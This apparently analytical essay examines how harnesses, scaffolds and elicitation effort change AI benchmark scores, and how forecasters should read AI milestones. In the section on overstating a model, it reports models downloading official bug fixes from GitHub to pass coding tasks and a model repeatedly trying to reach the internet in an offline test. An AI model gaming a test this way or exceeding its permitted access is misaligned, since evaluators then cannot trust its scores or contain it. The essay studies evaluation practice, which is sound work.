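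Of the 87 points between the top and bottom rows, 60 came from general tools and memory, before anyone wrote a procedure for unfamiliar games. This split is rough because the teams used different levels of reasoning effort, and a point near 100% is harder to gain than a point near 13%. The last two rows may also overstate the harnesses' performance. Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which Sol scored below 80, at a higher effort, and kept the better result. Tycho's designers used all 25 games to choose between versions of their system, so they had no unseen games left to test it on.

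The gains from a harness can fail to transfer to unseen games. The Decoder reports a small test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with an earlier hand-crafted harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same harness.

### When models write their own harnesses

If a model could write its own harness, the human work would matter much less. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* with nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, repeating each three times. Each model wrote a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3, then revised it twice, each time using the scores and logs from five development games. Lehmann and Vahdati then tested all three versions on those five games and on 20 others not used in the revisions, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

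Two rounds of revision raised the average score on the 20 held-out games by 2.80 points, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35. This figure measures how much the models gained by revising harnesses they already had, not the value of having one, which the tests of Sol and Astra show can be very large.

The scores on the development games rose by 8.42 points, three times the gain on the held-out games. Someone who tested only on the development games would have concluded that the revisions worked well. The models had fixed problems specific to those five games, much as a human designer would after looking repeatedly at the same few. They also changed at least 84 lines of harness code in each of the 54 revisions, even where the older version was better. Keeping whichever version did best on the development games would have raised the held-out gain to 4.53 points, although Lehmann and Vahdati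 devised this rule after seeing the results.

The harnesses that Opus 5 wrote for itself averaged about 40% after two revisions. The same model scored 96.2% in Berman's much simpler environment, though on all 25 games. This is probably because the model could think more during play in Berman's test, where it worked throughout and could write a new program whenever it understood something new. Its own harnesses relied mainly on code written in advance and consulted the model only 14 to 18 times per game. GPT-6 Astra scored between 92.6% and 97.6% with harnesses it designed itself, but did slightly better with the simple harness that preserves its reasoning.

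### Why coding harnesses matter less

The results in software engineering are very different. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Two of the harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with long instructions, several tools and automatic summaries. The third, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. They also reran the same combinations with nothing changed, which earlier comparisons had rarely done.

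In the median case, switching harnesses changed the outcome on 13% of the hardest tasks, the same share as rerunning an unchanged harness. On a larger set of tasks, the most elaborate harness, Claude Code, and the simplest, mini-SWE-agent, were practically equal. Their average difference across four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

There were exceptions in both directions. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points worse than the others with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, apparently because it did not continue replies that hit a length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it was 14 points better than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks. Both differences seem specific to the combination of software and model, so a result with one model is a poor guide to results with another.

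Costs varied more than success rates. In Liu and Han's comparison, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for one. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models with three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found a much larger gap in the number of tokens used (the small pieces of text that models process). Success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, but the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That count includes text the model had already processed in an earlier step, which providers usually charge less for, and the harnesses do not all count tokens the same way. Liu and Han used actual prices, so their figures are a better guide to what a user would pay.

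Giving a model a command line and a memory of its own work makes an enormous difference, whereas polishing a harness that already has them usually makes little. That reconciles the coding and game results. All the coding harnesses provide both, and models have had a lot of training in that setting, while ARC Prize's Standard harness provides no command line and discards the model's reasoning. Liu's test of five harness components, in which tools accounted for 70% of the benefit, supports the same conclusion.

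### Does the benefit shrink as models improve?

One reason to expect this is that a stronger model can write for itself what a weaker one had to be given. The public ARC-AGI-3 games provide some evidence. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Claude Code on its own scored 42.8% and the Schema harness about 99%, a gap of 56 points. *Schema*, the paper on the harness, reports that Fable 5 cleared all 25 games with it and 14 with Claude Code. With Opus 5, Berman's plain environment scored 96.2% and the best specialised harness 100%. Strands Agents scored 99.95% with Opus 5 using its general open-source software for building agents. The gain from specialised work almost vanished in one generation of models, although this is partly because scores cannot exceed 100% and may also be due to Opus 5's training.

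The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compares how 13 models did at coding in their makers' harnesses and in a generic one. GPT-6 Luna lost 9.8 points in the generic harness, while Claude Opus 5.5 gained 3.4 and Fable 5.2 lost 0.4. Stronger models tended to lose less, but the trend is weak. General strength explained only about 30% of the variation, and the result just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051).

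*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that a stronger model can depend more on its scaffold than weaker ones do. Starace had predicted that the strongest models would depend least. GAIA is a set of tasks for a general assistant, such as finding a fact on the web and calculating something from it. The paper tested five models in three scaffolds. One was a simple loop of reasoning and acting. The other two separated planning from acting, and one of them also had the model rate its progress. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, a larger change than for the two smaller Claude models. It changed GPT-5.5's score by only 6 points.

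The 28-point gap is uncertain. It excludes runs spoiled by a software defect, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simple scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so the result combines the effects of planning and tools. Noise alone would produce a gap between the best and worst of three scores, even if the scaffolds were equally good. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so a scaffold that forced them to plan may have replaced a capability that users would normally have.

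Whether a harness helps less as models improve seems to depend on what it provides. Strong models now write their own grid readers, simulators and search programs, so harnesses that contain these are becoming less useful. But a model can't restore reasoning that the harness has deleted, or run a program without somewhere to run it. Even Astra, the strongest model in these comparisons, lost at least 36 points without its memory.

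Estimates of these gains also go out of date. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues measured the gain from each technique by the extra training compute that would produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than 5 times the training compute, and some more than 20 times. Further training for a technique usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth in training compute of about 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate a 5-fold gain is worth a little over a year and a 20-fold gain about two years. But some of those techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use, have since become part of how companies train their models, so a tester who adds them today may gain much less than the 2023 multipliers.

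### Two ways to misjudge a model

Capability elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model can give. Testers can understate a model's ability by trying too little, or overstate it by building so much themselves that they credit the model with their own work.

Testers often understate what a model can do, and the cause is often mundane. Starace cites an estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that its scoring code was rejecting some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. OpenAI says it was previously surprised by a low public score, then found that the harness was dropping the model's reasoning.

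Testers can also credit the model with too much by accident. In Liu and Han's early runs, the models had web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official bug fix from GitHub in 71% of their trials. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. When Berman ran Sol in his offline environment, it tried to reach the internet in 7 of 25 sessions. A designer who has solved a game and then writes advice about it into the instructions also gives the model part of the solution.

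Which of the two errors is worse depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could carry out a cyberattack. If its testers give the model no memory or command line, they may declare it safe, and a user could later add those tools and find that it can carry out the attack. If the testers are security experts who write the difficult steps into the harness, the company may withhold a model that couldn't carry out the attack without their expertise. Companies usually worry more about the first error, since it can't be corrected once people are using the model. The second is just as damaging for a forecaster who wants to know how soon models will take over a task without expert help.

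### Whom should the tester imitate?

How much help a tester should give a model depends on whose results the test is meant to predict. A typical user opens a product and types a request, so the product as sold is the right harness. A well-funded company can spend months adapting a harness to its own work. An attacker with money and skill might do the same, and could also train the model further.

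Companies' safety frameworks have generally aimed at the last of these. In its October 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic told testers to assume that people might steal the model or get round its safeguards, and to consider what a realistic attacker could add through scaffolding, further training and expert prompting. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI aimed to approximate everything an adversary could extract, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Neither approach quite measures the highest score anyone could reach, because attackers also have limited resources.

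Outside evaluators often have less time and less access. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, mostly using two general scaffolds of its own. One is a simple loop. In the other, Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions, other copies rate them, and only the top-rated one is carried out. Critics suspected that Claude Code and Codex would do much better, because their makers had tuned them for their own models. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, no better than a coin toss, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

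METR suggests this is unsurprising because the companies designed the products for use with somebody watching. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, ended many runs by offering to do more work, although there was no user. METR also notes that its connection between the products and its test software was rough, so the products might do somewhat better with a more careful setup. But for these models, METR's own cheaper scaffolds did not noticeably understate what the companies' products could do.

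The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has made such comparisons easier with Inspect, a free program for running evaluations that lets testers change the scaffold while keeping the tasks the same. METR and Starace both used it. But shared software cannot give testers information that only the developer has. METR's risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, relied partly on what OpenAI told METR about elicitation and expected abilities.

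### When to stop

A natural rule is to stop when more effort no longer raises the score. METR applied this rule to the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The model's results were still improving as it approached the initial limit of 8 million tokens per task, so METR quadrupled the limit, but the estimate hardly changed.

A flat curve can still mislead, because it shows only that more of the same kind of help doesn't raise the score. Astra's runs under the Standard harness cost between $26,000 and $50,000 and never scored above 62.7%, while every run with the Provider Adapter cost less than $24,000 and scored at least 96.7%. A tester who only kept raising the Standard harness's budget would have underestimated Astra. Before stopping, testers should therefore change the kind of help as well as the amount. Reading transcripts is a good way to find out what is missing. METR read the runs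 on tasks where one scaffold did much worse than another, to see whether something had broken. OpenAI likewise found its two settings by asking why Sol kept forgetting its own plans.

Noise also makes it hard to tell which changes are improvements. Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times on the same 20 games, and its scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks will detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while 445 tasks will detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. A team that tries twenty harnesses on 45 tasks and keeps the best will probably keep one that scored well by luck. A tester can guard against this by choosing between harnesses on one set of tasks, measuring the winner on another, and stopping when the gains on the second set are no larger than the variation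 between reruns.

If a test is meant to imitate a particular kind of user, that user's resources set a simpler limit on the tester's effort. A tester gains little by working for six months on a harness to predict what a small business will get from a model next week. For a company deciding whether a model is safe to release, the relevant resources are those a capable attacker would have over the whole time the model will be available, which may be years. No one can run a test for that long, so a result just below the danger level is weak evidence that the model is safe.

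### What a report should state

A test report should state the budget first, including money, tokens, time and the number of attempts per task. Berman's Opus 5 result was 96.2% with one attempt at each game and 99.3% with two, so a score without the number of attempts is incomplete. Vats and Golev would add the cost of each solved task and the time a user has to wait.

A report should also describe the harness in enough detail for others to rebuild it, including the version number, tools, memory handling and any advice about the task. ARC Prize labels each of Astra's scores with the harness used and publishes the software. Because chance alone can make a change of harness look important, Liu and Han recommend also reporting the result of a rerun with nothing changed.

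Readers need to know which tasks the testers used while developing the harness and which they held back. The public ARC-AGI-3 games can't serve as held-out tasks for a team that has studied them for months, or for a model whose makers may have trained on them.

Nearly all these reports omit the human effort involved. Lehmann and Vahdati put the computing cost of their experiment at no less than $18,129, but few of the people who built specialised harnesses say how many weeks they spent or how well they knew the games. METR is a partial exception. Starace notes that it spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its main study and less on the others. If reports gave person-hours, divided between general tools and the particular task, readers could judge how much of a score to expect on the next task without hiring the same people again.

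## What should a forecaster infer from a landmark victory?

When a program beats a champion, a forecaster usually cares less about the game than about whether the same methods will soon work elsewhere. The answer depends on how the program won, and a calculation with made-up numbers shows how much.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that current methods will soon spread to other tasks. A team then wins a famous contest with a program full of hand-written knowledge. Determined teams can often do this whether or not their methods are any use elsewhere, so the forecaster judges such a win 60% likely if the methods will spread and 50% likely if they won't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that they will spread:

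(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.55

Now suppose the team had won without task-specific work, which the forecaster judges 40% likely if the methods will spread and only 10% likely if they won't:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.80

The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 1.2 for the hand-built win and 4 for the win that took no task-specific work. On the day of a win, nobody outside the team knows how much of the system was built by hand. A forecaster who is 70% sure that the win took no task-specific work should take a weighted average of the two results, which is about 72%.

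A win that relied on task-specific engineering mainly helps a forecaster judge whether a well-funded team could master another task by doing similar work again. For similar reasons, Brundage suggested that forecasters describe several "states of the art" rather than one, and state the hardware, data and human input behind each.

The likelihoods in the example are invented, and real forecasters disagree about the right values. Much of the disagreement is about whether general methods tend to overtake hand-built ones, and how soon.

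### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument that they do is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation win in the end, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan a project as if the available compute were fixed. On that assumption, adding their own knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But soon after a typical project ends, far more compute becomes available.

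Sutton describes a pattern. Researchers first build their knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term and is satisfying. Later the system stops improving, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. Finally, somebody succeeds with the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning.

Chess is Sutton's first example. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov in 1997. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using knowledge of the game to avoid search, which Sutton says proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale and learned from self-play. His other two examples are a 1970s speech-recognition contest, in which statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and computer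 vision, where neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton's account of Deep Blue's 1997 victory is too simple, since the team spent most of its last year on chess knowledge rather than faster search. Later chess history supports his argument much better, because Stockfish's learned evaluation function made the hand-written one redundant.

Compute also accounts for a large share of measured progress in computer chess. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021 on ordinary desktop processors from the same years. The newer processor searched about eight times as many positions per second, which explained 30–50% of the gain in Elo rating. Better algorithms explained the rest. This is consistent with Sutton's argument, because the improved algorithms included a neural network that learned to evaluate positions.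 But waiting for faster chips would have delivered at most half of the progress.

In Go, the evidence supports Sutton on final strength but not on training compute. Although AlphaGo Zero did better without human games, KataGo's Go-specific knowledge reduced the compute needed for training, so calling such knowledge "irrelevant" is too strong. But the saving equaled only about eight months of growth in compute, which is roughly what one would expect from Sutton's argument.

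### Brooks: the human work moves elsewhere

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, in which he argues that people who celebrate learning from data overlook the human ingenuity that goes into it. Convolution, for example, builds in what people know about images, and people also choose the network, the training procedure and the data.

Brooks's best example is a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not do this, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. An engineer could build in a way of recognising colours under different lighting, or someone could assemble a training set large enough for the network to learn it. Brooks thinks the second option is just as much a way of building in knowledge, and calls the claim that it removes people from the process "sleight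 of hand".

He also doubted that the approach was affordable. Chips were improving more slowly, only very large companies could pay for the biggest training runs, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. His alternative lesson is to count the total cost of a solution, including all the human work.

Sutton accepts that modern networks still use convolution and a few similar ideas, so he and Brooks differ little on whether to allow some built-in structure. Their disagreement about where human work goes is more important, and later events favour Brooks. The clearest sign is the money that AI companies now spend on expert-written examples and training environments.

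Brooks was right that chip progress was slowing, but so far wrong about the consequence. Training compute kept growing about fourfold a year because companies bought more chips. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found the same pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where designers spent money to increase compute faster than hardware improved and got better systems. But it also warns that such gains are becoming hard to afford as chip progress slows. A forecaster who relies on Sutton is therefore partly predicting how much developers will spend on compute.

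### Marcus: games are closed-ended

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, objects that Sutton chose examples from closed-ended domains. Games, object categorization and speech transcription have a fixed form and definite right answers, but common-sense reasoning does not. Marcus gives the example of the Apollo 13 mission, whose engineers had to improvise a repair to an air filter while the astronauts were running out of air. He doubts that trial-and-error learning without built-in knowledge could handle a one-off problem like that.

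Marcus's evidence came from GPT-2, the language model that preceded GPT-3. He gave it a story in which someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, then asked where the clothes were. GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house". When two of six frogs left a log and three more joined, it answered that there were seventeen frogs. Both answers were of the right type, a place and a number, but the model had not kept track of what happened. Marcus concluded that systems would "forever resemble GPT-2" unless they reasoned over detailed internal models of the world, and he recommended combining learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning.

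This prediction has held up poorly, as general models' results in mathematics show. The hybrid approach led there first, with AlphaGeometry, but only for about a year.

Two parts of the objection still hold. Mathematics and programming are far more open than Go, but a computer can often check the answer, so they suit training by trial and error. Progress there is weaker evidence about work such as negotiating or treating patients, where nobody can mark thousands of attempts quickly. Marcus was also right that explicit models of a situation are useful. The Schema harness relied on them in ARC-AGI-3's games, and Opus 5 later built some without being told to. This fits Sutton's advice to build systems that can discover such models, rather than building in the ones people have discovered.

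### What did AlphaGo Zero show?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, who had argued for years about the speed of AI progress, drew opposite conclusions from AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks one AI system could improve so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world, a scenario the two call "foom". Hanson, an economist, thinks this very unlikely and expects broad ability to come from a great many specialised parts, built by many companies that trade with each other.

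In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero supported his side of the debate with Hanson for three reasons. The program discarded centuries of accumulated Go knowledge and got stronger, whereas Hanson's view treats the need for such knowledge as the main obstacle to rapid gains. One company built it from a few simple parts, without relying on a market of specialist suppliers. And Go programs went from losing to professionals to being far beyond them in about two years, without any system improving itself. Yudkowsky granted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But he thought progress in Go would have looked different if AI progress were really slow and domain-specific.

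Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could gain on the whole world across tasks as varied as those in the economy. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that are superhuman at something, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, a standard statistical method. AlphaGo Zero added a good new one. But most real problems take complicated combinations of tools, and managing the complexity is the hard part. Hanson had always expected more simple, general tools to appear, so AlphaGo Zero told him little.

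In terms of the invented example, Yudkowsky treats AlphaGo Zero as a win with a high likelihood ratio, and Hanson treats its ratio as close to 1. Hanson is right that one board game can't show how many tools a broad system needs, but his reply gives too little weight to how much the new tool replaced. Earlier Go programs were complicated combinations of hand-made parts, and a simpler program beat them. This was at least modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view that simple designs can take over from complicated ones. A series of systems that became able to do many more things without becoming more complicated would have been more informative.

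A single language model can now answer trivia questions, write software, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games, and Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress looks far too long. But no laboratory has left the others behind as Yudkowsky's scenario requires. Facebook and then Wu built strong Go programs on AlphaZero's method, and OpenAI and Google reached olympiad gold in the same year. The firms that supply AI companies with experts and training data also look much like the market Hanson described. The evidence so far favours Yudkowsky on how general simple methods can be and Hanson on how widely the gains are shared.

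### The forecast that Go was ten years away

When Google announced AlphaGo in January 2016, Google Research's *AlphaGo* said that experts had expected it to take at least another ten years for a computer to beat an elite professional. On the tenth anniversary, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the win came a decade before many experts had thought possible.

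AlphaGo's victory was a real surprise, but the claim that the whole field expected Go to take another decade is stronger than the evidence, which seems to be remarks by individuals rather than a survey. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that a win without a handicap might take ten years, while saying he did not like making predictions. In HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, a specialist in computer games recalls telling people since the 1990s that champion-level Go would arrive around 2035. Others had said publicly before AlphaGo that Coulom was too pessimistic.

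Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) gave forecasters data on areas that included chess, Go and the factoring of large numbers. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from better hardware, so algorithms supplied roughly a third to a half of the total. Improvement was mostly gradual and fairly smooth over several years. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the estimate but gives it low confidence.

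Figures like these support extending the past trend, but AlphaGo broke the trend in Go. The hardware used during play does not explain the break, since AlphaGo running on a single machine was still rated about 960 Elo points above Crazy Stone. The main new ingredient was a kind of neural network that had already succeeded at recognising images. A smooth curve for one task reflects only the methods people have tried on that task, so forecasters cannot use it to predict when a general method will arrive from another field. Someone following image recognition in 2014 had a better chance of predicting AlphaGo than someone following only Go.

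### Surveys that limit the human input

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones, months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Several questions limited what people could supply to the AI. One asked when AI would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. It listed Lee's lifetime total as probably 50,000 games and AlphaGo's as probably 100 million. Another asked when AI would outperform professional testers on all Atari games with no game-specific knowledge. The survey counted a milestone as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year of choosing to.

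The table compares the years in which the median respondent saw an even chance with what has happened since.

| Milestone | Limit on the input | Even chance by | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | None | 2019 | Pluribus beat professionals in 2019, though not in a tournament |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | Only a video of the screen | 2021 | In 2019 AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players, with data taken directly from the game |
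| Beat the best Go players | As many games as they have played | About 2025 | No known program; AlphaGo Zero used 4.9 million games |
| Match a novice at a randomly chosen computer game | Under ten minutes of play | 2026 | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard university mathematics contest | None | 2051 | General models reached olympiad gold in 2025 and solved research-level problems in 2026 |

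The respondents did well on poker, for which researchers were already building special programs. They were also roughly right about unfamiliar games, although ARC-AGI-3's puzzles are much simpler than most commercial games and its score counts actions, not minutes. Their forecast for mathematics was about 25 years too late. Few people in 2016 were building a system for the Putnam, so a forecast based on the progress of purpose-built programs would have had little to extrapolate from, and general models reached the milestone first.

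The Go milestone is the hardest to score. Researchers lost interest in the game, so the lack of a program trained on 50,000 games doesn't show that a leading laboratory couldn't make one. Respondents to the 2023 survey still gave such a program an even chance of appearing within ten years. A forecaster would learn more from milestones that limit human input than from an ordinary victory, but companies have little reason to attempt them.

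*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* gives the short-term forecasts of the 352 experts surveyed a Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so perfect forecasts score 0. This result is less flattering than Alexander's joke in *Through a Glass Darkly* that these experts were the only people who foresaw the AI revolution.

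Even this score depends on judgements about human input. A commenter on the scoring post argued that AI had not won at StarCraft because AlphaStar had not beaten the champions. The video condition is another reason to doubt the win.

The wording of the questions also changed the answers. Some respondents gave a year for each probability and others gave a probability for each year, and the second method produced later dates. In 2023, the first group put an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. An error of a few years on a single milestone is therefore weak evidence of how well respondents understood AI, but question wording less easily explains an error of 25 years.

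Researchers in later surveys mostly predicted earlier dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey in which researchers expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, whose forecasts for tasks also included in the 2022 survey were one year earlier on average.

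The 2023 respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". Three years after the survey, in November 2026, AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. Whether that meets the milestone depends on how much mathematicians guided the work. If it does, the forecast was about 24 years too long, and it would still be about 19 years too long if a fully independent proof took another five.

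### What if there had been half as many researchers?

Both surveys also asked how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with less of each of five inputs. In 2016, the median answers were:

| Change to the past decade | Progress lost |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% |
| Half as much effort on training data | 40% |
| Half as much funding | 40% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
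| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% |

If halving effort loses 30% of progress, progress rises roughly with the square root of effort. In 2023, respondents again thought the fall in computing costs mattered most and put researcher effort among the inputs that mattered least, this time along with progress in algorithms. Grace and colleagues note that the answers for the five inputs were fairly close together, which counts against the idea that cheap computing drives nearly all progress. They also suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered 0% or 100%.

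These answers mildly support Sutton, but they can't separate general from task-specific work, because "researcher effort" includes both inventing a new learning method and tuning a program for a single game. It would have been more useful to ask what would be lost if researchers had done only one of the two.

### Time horizons

Brundage, reviewing earlier studies of technology forecasting, found that quantitative forecasts generally did better than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts better than long-term ones. This is an argument for measuring AI progress often and extending the trend a short way, instead of waiting for the next famous victory. METR's time horizon has become one of the main measures forecasters use this way.

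METR records how long skilled people take to do each of a large set of tasks, then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to its success rate. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model that completes 90% of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, half of those that take two hours and 10% of those that take 16 hours has a time horizon of two hours. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and METR reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

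For forecasting, a measure that tests a series of models on many tasks has several advantages over a contest. The same model attempts every task, mostly with a general scaffold, so testers can't raise the score by building a new program for each one. Because there are many tasks, one lucky result has little effect. The measure also puts successive models on one scale, whereas Deep Blue's win was a single result with no obvious next one to compare it with.

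However, METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and companies buy a lot of purpose-made training data for software. How much this weakens the forecast depends on how the data affects the models.

If the special training multiplies the horizon by a constant, it causes only a small error in a forecast. Suppose it makes a model's horizon on software four times as long as on comparable work that nobody trained it for. Four times is two doublings, so the other work would lag by about seven months. The error is much larger if special training accounts for part of the growth. Suppose the horizon would double only every 7.2 months without it. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 100-fold on software and about 10-fold on other work.

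Outsiders can't yet tell which case is closer to the truth, because companies don't publish what they train on. The best check would be to measure horizons in fields that companies have neglected. McPheeters's StarCraft test is a small, inconclusive example.

For some forecasts, the distinction between general and task-specific training matters little. An employer forecasting when AI will be able to do a company's bookkeeping need not care whether the model learned from general text or from 10,000 bookkeeping exercises. If the work is valuable enough, somebody will pay for the exercises, and the forecast then depends on how long they take to prepare and whether a computer can mark them. The distinction matters far more when forecasting work that few people do, tasks that change quickly, or whether AI can learn a new job without outside help.

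Extrapolating from one task to another can go badly wrong, as chess shows. A forecaster who knew only the time horizons of the 2026 models would have expected them to play chess superbly, but in published tests they still play below grandmaster level.
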